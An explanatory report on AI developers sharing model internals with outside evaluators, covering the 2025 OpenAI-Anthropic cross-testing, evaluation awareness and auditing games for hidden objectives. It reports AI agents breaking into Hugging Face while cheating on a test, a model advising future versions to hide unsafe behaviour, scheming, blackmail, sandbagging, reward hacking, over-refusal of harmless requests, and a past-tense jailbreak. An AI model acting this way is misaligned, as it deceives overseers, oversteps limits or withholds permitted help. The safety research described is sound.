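# Sharing model internals for AI safety: why it may be needed, and what companies are reluctant to disclose

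## What are model internals, and who would see them?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A handful of companies build the most capable models and sell access to them over the internet. A customer types a request, the company's computers run the model, and an answer comes back. Model internals are everything about the model beyond those answers. They include the numbers that make up the model, the values it computes while producing an answer, its design, any reasoning text it produces before answering, and its training data and records.

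Anyone can learn something about a model's safety by asking it questions. But some important facts may not show in its answers, such as whether training rewarded it for cheating or whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. Much of the evidence for these is in the model's internals, most of which companies guard for business and security reasons. How much they should share depends on what is being shared and who would receive it.

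Four developers come up repeatedly in this debate. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) makes Gemini, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models.

Several organizations examine AI developers' work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do on their own. It aims to assess the near-term risk that people lose control of such systems, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, designs ways to keep an AI system in check even if nobody can trust it. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents, which are models that act through software tools, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat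 on a cybersecurity test, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. METR and Redwood together documented this incident, which comes up often. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

### How a model comes about, and what each step leaves behind

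To make the training data, the developer collects a huge quantity of text, discards what it does not want, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers also choose the architecture, which is how many layers of arithmetic the model has, how wide they are, and how each feeds the next. The layers contain the weights, billions of numbers that start as random values, so the model produces gibberish at first.

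In the first stage, pre-training, a program feeds the model passages of text. For each position the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. If only three tokens were possible and their logits were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −ln p for that token. The loss is 0.41 if the first token came next and 2.41 if the third did. The program then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over trillions of tokens turns the initially random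 weights into a model that writes well.

At different points during training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, partly so that it can resume if training crashes. Each checkpoint is a working model, but customers normally use only the last one.

A pre-trained model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further, first on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks. An environment supplies the task and its setting, such as a faulty program with a set of tests. A grader, which may be code, a person or another model, gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If a loophole in the tests lets the model score as well by deleting a test as by repairing the program, training will strengthen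 the habit of deleting tests. Nobody can simply read that habit from the finished weights, but the environment, the rewards and the transcripts of the attempts (the rollouts) can show where it came from.

When a customer uses the model, the weights stay fixed. The customer's text passes through the layers, and each layer produces activations, the intermediate numbers for that input. The last layer produces logits, which are converted into probabilities. The system uses these to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Activations disappear after the computation unless someone records them, so an evaluator who wants them needs access to the running model or a recording.

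Reasoning models also produce a chain of thought, text that comes before the answer and that developers often hide from users. It can help anyone watching for misconduct by the model. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that monitors can more reliably catch a model that states an intention to cheat in its chain of thought than one that leaves the intention out.

The company builds safeguards around the model, such as filters on requests and answers, and sealed-off computing environments called sandboxes. Other software monitors the model and logs what it does. OpenAI divides a model's development and use into research, in which it trains and tests the model in sandboxes; internal deployment, in which its own employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment, in which customers first get access. Logs from the first two stages therefore record behavior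 that no customer could have seen.

### The ladder of access

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box, which describe how much of a system an outsider can see, come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) applied them to AI audits and added its own category, outside-the-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and analyse its outputs. Under its definitions, grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system runs, such as the chain of thought, sampling probabilities or some activations, and white-box access adds the full activations, the weights and the architecture.

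Outside-the-box access is separate from the ladder and covers relevant training data and training details, source code, documentation, logs and the organisation's own records. Brundage and colleagues also include the ability to do custom fine-tuning and access to "helpful-only" models. These are versions with minimal safety restrictions, which let a tester measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

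Each kind of access allows different tests. With queries alone, an evaluator can run a set of test questions or write attacks by hand. Probabilities can guide an automated search for a prompt that breaks the model's restrictions, because they show whether a failed attempt came close. Gradients let the evaluator calculate which change to the input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, and activations let researchers study the mechanism behind a behaviour. Even the complete weights would not directly show which documents went into training, or whether the company's monitors cover every place where its staff run the model. An evaluator who had all of the company's documents but could not query the model would be unable to check the company's description of it.

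That last case is the best argument for treating black-box access as a minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on evidence in AI auditing, defends this minimum for any informative audit because black-box access yields concrete evidence about the system under review, testers can easily repeat their queries, and the method does not depend on how the system works inside. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access.

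Papers draw the lines between these levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. They also differ on chain of thought, which Brundage and colleagues treat as grey-box, although Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, acknowledge that black-box testers sometimes receive it. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "black-box evaluation" alone what the evaluators saw, and Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

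Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time, which a single scale would combine. An evaluator with extensive access for four days may find less than one with modest access for a month. They note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators can also use a model's weights without being able to copy them. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. It lets an evaluator indirectly run any process on the model, such as computing gradients or fine-tuning it.

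In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that, apart from a few limited pilots, evaluators rarely if ever received training data, chains of thought, activations or even basic documents on training. Some of this changed within the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. Later, outsiders known as embedded evaluators began working inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a news-agency report of October 2026, six METR employees have hardware, office space and system access at Anthropic roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. They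 cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR thus has broad outside-the-box access at Anthropic without the architecture that full white-box access would include, which shows that companies do not always grant levels of access in order.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and two firms that analyse AI models, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with access to relevant checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research is to receive relevant code and datasets, training results with the available reasoning traces and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate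 checkpoints.

| Item | What it is | A safety question it helps to answer | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text and other material the model learned from | Did the developer remove instructions for making weapons? | Company staff; OpenAI's assessors where an evaluation needs it |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies from different points in training | When did a bad habit first appear? | Company staff; METR and Apollo Research for selected OpenAI models |
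| Weights | The numbers learned in training | What could someone make the model do by retraining it? | Authorised company staff; anyone, if the company releases them |
| Activations | Intermediate numbers computed on a given input | Does the model register a test without mentioning it? | Company researchers; outsiders seldom |
| Output probabilities | The chance the model gives each possible next token | How close did it come to a harmful answer? | Company staff; users, where the interface returns them |
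| Chain of thought | Text a reasoning model produces before its answer | Did the model plan to cheat? | Company staff and monitors; METR in its 2026 review |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and rewards | Practice tasks and the scores for attempts at them | Did training pay the model for cheating? | Company staff; Apollo Research in part, at OpenAI |
| Safeguard code | Filters, sandboxes and other controls around the model | Would the controls hold under attack? | Company staff; outsiders mostly test its effects |
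| Monitoring logs | Records of what the model did and what monitors flagged | Has it already misbehaved inside the company? | Company staff; METR for one OpenAI training run |

### Four kinds of recipient

A rival developer has the skill to use almost anything it receives. Architecture details, training data and reinforcement-learning environments would help it build a better product, and the weights would give it the product itself. It also has a legitimate use for safety information, because it trains similar models by similar methods and may have the same fault without knowing it. Often it doesn't need the raw material for this. UA.News mentions OpenAI's published finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. Another developer can search its own transcripts for the same pattern without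 OpenAI's weights.

An independent evaluator uses internals to check the developer's claims and mainly passes on its judgement. For its 2026 review, METR prepared a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Evaluators' access varies considerably. NDTV reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a single chapter of a risk report, in the lowest. Even embedded staff see only part of a company. None of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

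Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently pass know-how from one to another. One remedy, which Brundage and colleagues borrow from corporate mergers, is a "clean team" of people who see confidential material but have no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

Government institutes have knowledge of national security that few private bodies have, and they can use their access to help get problems fixed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, to learn how the system's parts fitted together. CAISI later found two new vulnerabilities in the product and combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, producing an attack that succeeded about half the time. However, official status does not guarantee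 that an institute can check everything. In April 2026, UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticised this gap because it left outsiders with only OpenAI's assurance.

The public includes customers choosing a product, voters, journalists and thousands of researchers who might spot what a small team missed, but also every rival and attacker. When a company discloses internals to an evaluator, it shares them with one group under contract and knows whom to hold responsible for a breach. It cannot recall the copies once it has published a model's weights. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that publication alone could create well-founded trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

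A company that discovers a loophole in one of its training environments can therefore share different evidence with different groups. An evaluator could examine the environment and query the affected checkpoints on the company's own machines. A government institute could test whether the resulting model attacks computer networks. Rival companies could receive a description of the loophole precise enough to look for it in their own training environments. The public could read the evaluator's conclusion and a statement of what the evaluator could not check.

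## What can AI companies learn by testing each other's models from outside?

Rival AI developers have so far cooperated on safety mainly by testing each other's released models and exchanging warnings, with little or no sharing of internals. In the most detailed public example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) reported on Anthropic's models, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported on OpenAI's.

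OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Newer models have replaced all six, so the scores are out of date, but the exercise still shows how much a skilled rival can learn from outside.

Each company accessed the other's models through a public API (application programming interface), which software developers use to send requests to a model and receive its answers. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have blocked the test questions. The results therefore describe the models themselves rather than ChatGPT or the Claude app, which add instructions and filters that might have stopped some of the bad behaviour.

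The two companies had somewhat different access to each other's models. OpenAI's report quotes passages of Claude's reasoning, but Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had to leave out every test that relies on a model's private reasoning text.

### What the companies found

OpenAI first tested whether models follow the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put its developer's instructions above a user's. In one test, the user tried to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. OpenAI also replayed conversations in which human testers had persuaded its own models to ignore their instructions, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3.

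OpenAI tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden answers, by disguising each of 60 questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models were weakest when OpenAI put the question in the past tense. For example, they refused to explain how to promote racism but would describe how people had promoted it. OpenAI's o3 resisted this trick more often.

The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini overall, but OpenAI attributed most of that gap to mistakes by its automated grader. In one case, a user asked how a landlord could hide his prejudice against certain tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which gave lawful criteria for choosing tenants and a reminder to apply them equally.

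The companies' models differed most clearly on hallucination, which is when a model states something false as fact. OpenAI asked the models for facts about real people and answers to short trivia questions, with web browsing switched off. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often, so they gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On the trivia questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

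A model can refuse most questions and still be unreliable when it answers. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the questions about music and got a quarter of the rest right, so out of 100 questions it would give about 5 correct answers and 14 false ones. Opus 4 declined 62% and got half of the rest right, so it would give 19 correct answers and 19 false ones.

Anthropic relied heavily on an automated auditor. A version of Claude Opus 4 with minimal safety restrictions played the user and invented situations from 250 starting instructions, and Claude then scored the conversations. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

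GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed help with making bombs and drugs and with planning terrorist attacks, usually after a simple direct request. o3 was about as cautious as Sonnet 4 but refused harmless requests more often, scoring high for this in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's refusal rates can't be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted refusals to do harmless work, while OpenAI counted refusals to answer factual questions. As a result, Sonnet 4 looks very willing in Anthropic's report and very reluctant in OpenAI's.

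Anthropic also found sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, to some degree in every model except o3. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 praised the courage of a simulated user who described coming off a psychiatric drug and claimed that a friend could now put out streetlights by walking under them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tested each other's models for scheming. OpenAI used 13 simulated tasks that it had designed with Apollo Research, and ran each 100 times. In one, the model had to tidy up an evaluation script and had information that its research funding depended on a low score. OpenAI checked whether the model planted bugs to keep the score down. Overall, the two companies' models showed almost no difference. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off. In Anthropic's fictional scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

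### Why the scores don't rank the models

Both companies warned against precise comparisons, partly because each had built many of its tests around its own models' weaknesses. OpenAI developed nearly all of its scheming tasks against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic designed the blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind. A rival's model may do well on such a test because it has different weaknesses. OpenAI said it had expected Claude's good result on the replayed conversations for this reason.

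The testers also knew less about running the other company's models. Anthropic's auditor connected OpenAI's models to software tools through a text format that Anthropic had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations, and Bowman and colleagues say their own set-up was almost certainly the cause.

A similar problem affected SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must finish an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one while being monitored. The Claude models succeeded at the secret task much more often than OpenAI's models. However, Anthropic's software discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns, and Bowman and colleagues think most of the gap came from differences in how well the models could work in this set-up. An outside tester can therefore mistake a model for a safe one when the testing software is limiting what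 it can do.

OpenAI also quotes reasoning in which Opus 4 and o3 each identified the situation as a possible test, and it acknowledges that this may have changed their behaviour.

The companies still found the exercise useful. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results largely confirmed its existing research priorities, and it valued the scenarios it would not normally have tried, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's tests. But Anthropic expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take so much organising. It thought that publishing test materials for anyone to run would scale better.

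### Access that a rival can withdraw

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude shortly before the two reports came out. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that, according to Anthropic, OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic said this breached its terms of service, which bar customers from using Claude to build competing products.

OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice. It called Anthropic's decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, later told TechCrunch that the dispute had nothing to do with the joint exercise.

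Even if the two were unrelated, the dispute shows how easily a company can lose this kind of access. A company can use the same API to look for dangerous behaviour in a rival's model and to work out how to beat it, and the rival can't always tell which the company is doing. A safety team may therefore lose its access because of what colleagues elsewhere in the company have done.

The rivalry has not eased since. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, with help from some of the same banks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that executives at each company pressed these banks for insight into the other's plans, and that some banks set up internal barriers to stop leaks.

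### The proposed testing agreement of 2026

A contract could make access depend less on goodwill. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had discussed one. SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a South Korean summary of that report, describes a legally binding agreement that the companies and their lawyers worked on earlier in the year. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to retain the other's data. That promise would address one fear, that the tester would train its own models on the answers.

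News reports conflict on whether OpenAI and Anthropic are still negotiating a deal to test each other's models. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) describe the talks as ongoing. SBS describes them as past and cites a person familiar with them who said it was unclear whether the companies had completed the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

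*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) goes further and says the companies abandoned the plan to test each other's models for unknown reasons, but it relies on a second-hand summary of the reporting. Both companies declined to comment. The original report's headline suggests that the talks ended or stalled, and none of these accounts describes a signed agreement.

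Ehsan suggests that legal liability makes companies' deals to test each other's models unstable. If a rival warns a company about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning becomes written evidence that the company knew of the risk. This may well worry company lawyers, but a warning from METR or a government institute would leave a similar record, and companies do give those organizations access. A rival, unlike them, can also use what it learns to compete.

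The agreement would also have left out unreleased models, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese summary of the same report. Testing would therefore have started only after customers had the models. That is a large gap, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack included an unreleased OpenAI model.

In July 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, proposed that rival laboratories review each other's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He also suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security.

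In September, Elon Musk named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and three or four Chinese companies as participants. He admitted that the system might be imperfect but argued that competitors would be much more likely to find problems. He also said that the rival laboratories had not accepted the idea, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

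### Shared standards and warnings

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also been discussing safety together, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the three had been working on a safety framework for several weeks but gave no details, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Mint reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports an industry-wide body to set safety standards, but Lehane's remarks do not make clear whether the three companies have agreed to create one.

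Common standards could fix some of the practical problems that arose in the 2025 tests. OpenAI concluded that more standardised testing software would make later exercises easier, and a shared way of connecting models to tools might have prevented many of the errors in Anthropic's tests.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objects that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could let them write the rules for everyone else and so protect their lead. His objection applies more strongly to rules about who may release a model than to a common format for tests. Some lawyers also doubt that antitrust law would allow the companies to coordinate closely.

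Companies can already warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about ways of defeating a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and abilities that could do widespread damage. A company that discovered the past-tense trick, for example, could warn the other members about it.

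### Finding a fault without finding its cause

A tester working through an API can show that a fault exists and narrow down when it appears. OpenAI switched Opus 4's reasoning on and off and found that the model schemed more when it reasoned, but could not learn why.

Perhaps training had rewarded Opus 4 for finishing tasks by any available means, or perhaps reasoning made the model better at finding loopholes. Anthropic would need to change the rewards in the first case, but might do better to monitor the reasoning in the second. OpenAI could not determine which explanation was right because it did not have Anthropic's training environments, rewards or checkpoints.

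It is just as hard to tell from outside whether one company's remedy would work for another. OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it released after the tests, cooperated less with misuse, partly because of a new training method called Safe Completions. Bowman and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 had also improved significantly on misuse.

Each company could confirm the other's improvement by repeating its own tests. But Anthropic could not tell through an API how much of GPT-5's improvement came from Safe Completions. Even with a full description of the method, Anthropic would have to train a version of Claude with it and test the result to know whether it worked, because Claude has different training data and training history.

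## What does access inside a model reveal that its answers do not?

OpenAI could not find out through an API why Claude Opus 4 schemed more when it reasoned. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box testing always has this kind of limit, and that evaluators need a model's weights, activations and gradients to get past it. Some later experiments support this argument, but in others the extra access made little difference or misled the evaluators.

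### What queries cannot settle

Casper and colleagues begin with the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different prompts of just ten tokens, so an evaluator can only try a tiny sample. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears once in a million conversations, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. Evaluators therefore write questions they expect to cause trouble, but they tend to miss kinds of trouble they did not expect. A backdoor is an extreme case, because the model behaves normally unless the input contains a particular trigger, which the evaluator would have to guess. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of them can prove that a model has no faults unless the evaluator makes further assumptions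 about the model.

Outside testers often can't tell what caused a result, partly because they can't test a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. This matters because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Asking the model for its reasons is little help, since language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how they made them. The developer can train the model on the examples it failed, but this may correct its behavior on those examples without fixing the underlying fault.

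Access to a model's internals lets an evaluator run tests that prompting alone does not allow. Searches guided by gradients often find prompts that break the model but look like gibberish, so no human tester would think to type them. An evaluator can also attack the activations directly. Activations are numbers and can be changed by any amount, whereas text consists of separate tokens and can't be shifted slightly in the direction a gradient indicates. If a model still refuses when an evaluator distorts its activations, that is stronger evidence that no prompt will break it. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

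Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to illustrate interpretability, the study of what a model's internal values represent. An evaluator who can see only a chatbot's answers can test whether it panders to users' politics by comparing the answers conservative and liberal users receive, but may never ask a question that exposes a difference. With access to the chatbot's internal values, called activations, the evaluator can train a probe, a small model that tries to predict a user's politics from them. If the probe fails, the chatbot probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them. The evaluator learns less if the probe succeeds, because the chatbot may represent a user's politics without using them in its answers.

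The paper reviews earlier research and does not compare testers who had different access to the same model. It also concedes that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that thorough analysis of a large model's computations remains an unsolved problem. One of its examples weakens the case for access, because outsiders got some of the benefit of white-box methods without OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights. They developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and then trying the same text on the closed models.

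Google took the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### Models that recognise a test

A model with evaluation awareness recognises when it is being tested, and may behave better as a result. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, one advantage of black-box audits is that their results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

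*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits Needham and colleagues with introducing the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025, when they showed that frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts that resemble ordinary use. The 2026 paper also cites a case, documented by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

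A model that mentions the test at least gives the evaluator a warning. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it, and then neither its answers nor its chain of thought would contain any sign. Activations might, and an evaluator who can change them has another option, called steering. The evaluator records the activations for prompts that look like tests and for prompts that look like ordinary use, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector v, a list of numbers that captures the difference. While the model runs, the evaluator adds a multiple of v to its activations h:

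h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Steering at three of its layers made the model worse at telling tests from ordinary use and changed its results on three separate tasks. Random vectors had none of these effects.

An evaluator could therefore run a safety test with and without steering. If the model behaves worse when steering stops it from recognising the test, the original result was probably too favourable. But steering also modestly reduced Llama's accuracy on general tasks, so a change in behaviour may come from damage to the model. The evaluator would need to rule this out, for example by repeating the test while steering with random vectors.

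### Searching for planted faults

Researchers test whether access to internals helps in practice by running auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask other people to find it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues published one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which is called reward hacking, and to conceal this objective.

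Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team with only API access did not find the objective, while a team with the model's weights and training data did (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

This result supports the case for deeper access, but it comes from a single game with one planted objective. The successful team had both weights and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The game included no harmless models, so it did not measure how often the teams would raise false alarms. The organisers could not rerun it with the same people, who now knew the answer.

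A model sandbags when it conceals its true abilities, which could make a dangerous model look safe. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI split into two teams. One team prepared five models for the other to test. Two of them, both versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless decoys. The first team could give any of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers.

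The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. The sandbaggers were hard to catch from outside because they had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers. The probes flagged one sandbagger on many tasks but also reacted to double negatives in harmless models.

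The testers then had another 80 person-hours, with the option to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance and exposed the one the testers had missed. However, some harmless models also improved with training, which made them look like sandbaggers too. In the end, the testers got two of five classifications right, slightly worse than guessing.

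Fine-tuning was thus better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. That may be enough for an evaluator who mainly needs to know what a model can do at full strength, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use fine-tuning for this purpose. They also warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

The sandbagging game had only one team of testers and too few models to give reliable success rates. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human testers with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods of planting each behaviour and two of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude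 Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using any internals. It removed the chat formatting and had the model continue the beginnings of many different texts. The five white-box tools helped only with the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

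Extra access can do harm if a misleading tool wastes an evaluator's limited time, even though white-box access still allows every black-box test. When the agent steered models towards honesty, its success rate fell to 22.3%, because the models' answers often included false admissions of faults, which the agent then pursued.

The agent also failed to use good evidence. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can label. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the tool found features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The same tool did help the agent find one group of models' bias against AI regulation, in 8 of 16 runs versus 1 of 16 without it. Two black-box tools found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

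These black-box tools need more than an ordinary chat window. The tester must be able to remove the chat formatting or write the first words of the model's answer. Allowing both would be a small concession for a company reluctant to share internals, because it would not reveal the model's weights or activations.

### Trading access for queries

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit gains from deeper access, more data and more computing power. They varied these resources together and trained probes to carry out three kinds of audit. For the first two audits, they built small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories, such as loan applicants to approve or reject. For the third, they used four open-weight language models.

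| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer report the answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, logit, then three hidden layers | Prediction, logit, then three hidden layers | Reply text, token probabilities, then activations at six depths |
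| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 labelled conversations per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 weights | 500 to 100,000 weights | About 1,200 to 30,000 weights |
| Score | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

Hidden layers are the layers between a model's input and its output. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

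In the fairness audit, the probe estimated the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A classifier that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it by counting approvals, without looking inside the model. Counting approvals for 50 people from each group would give a standard error of about 0.10, which would fall to 0.01 with 5,000 people from each group.

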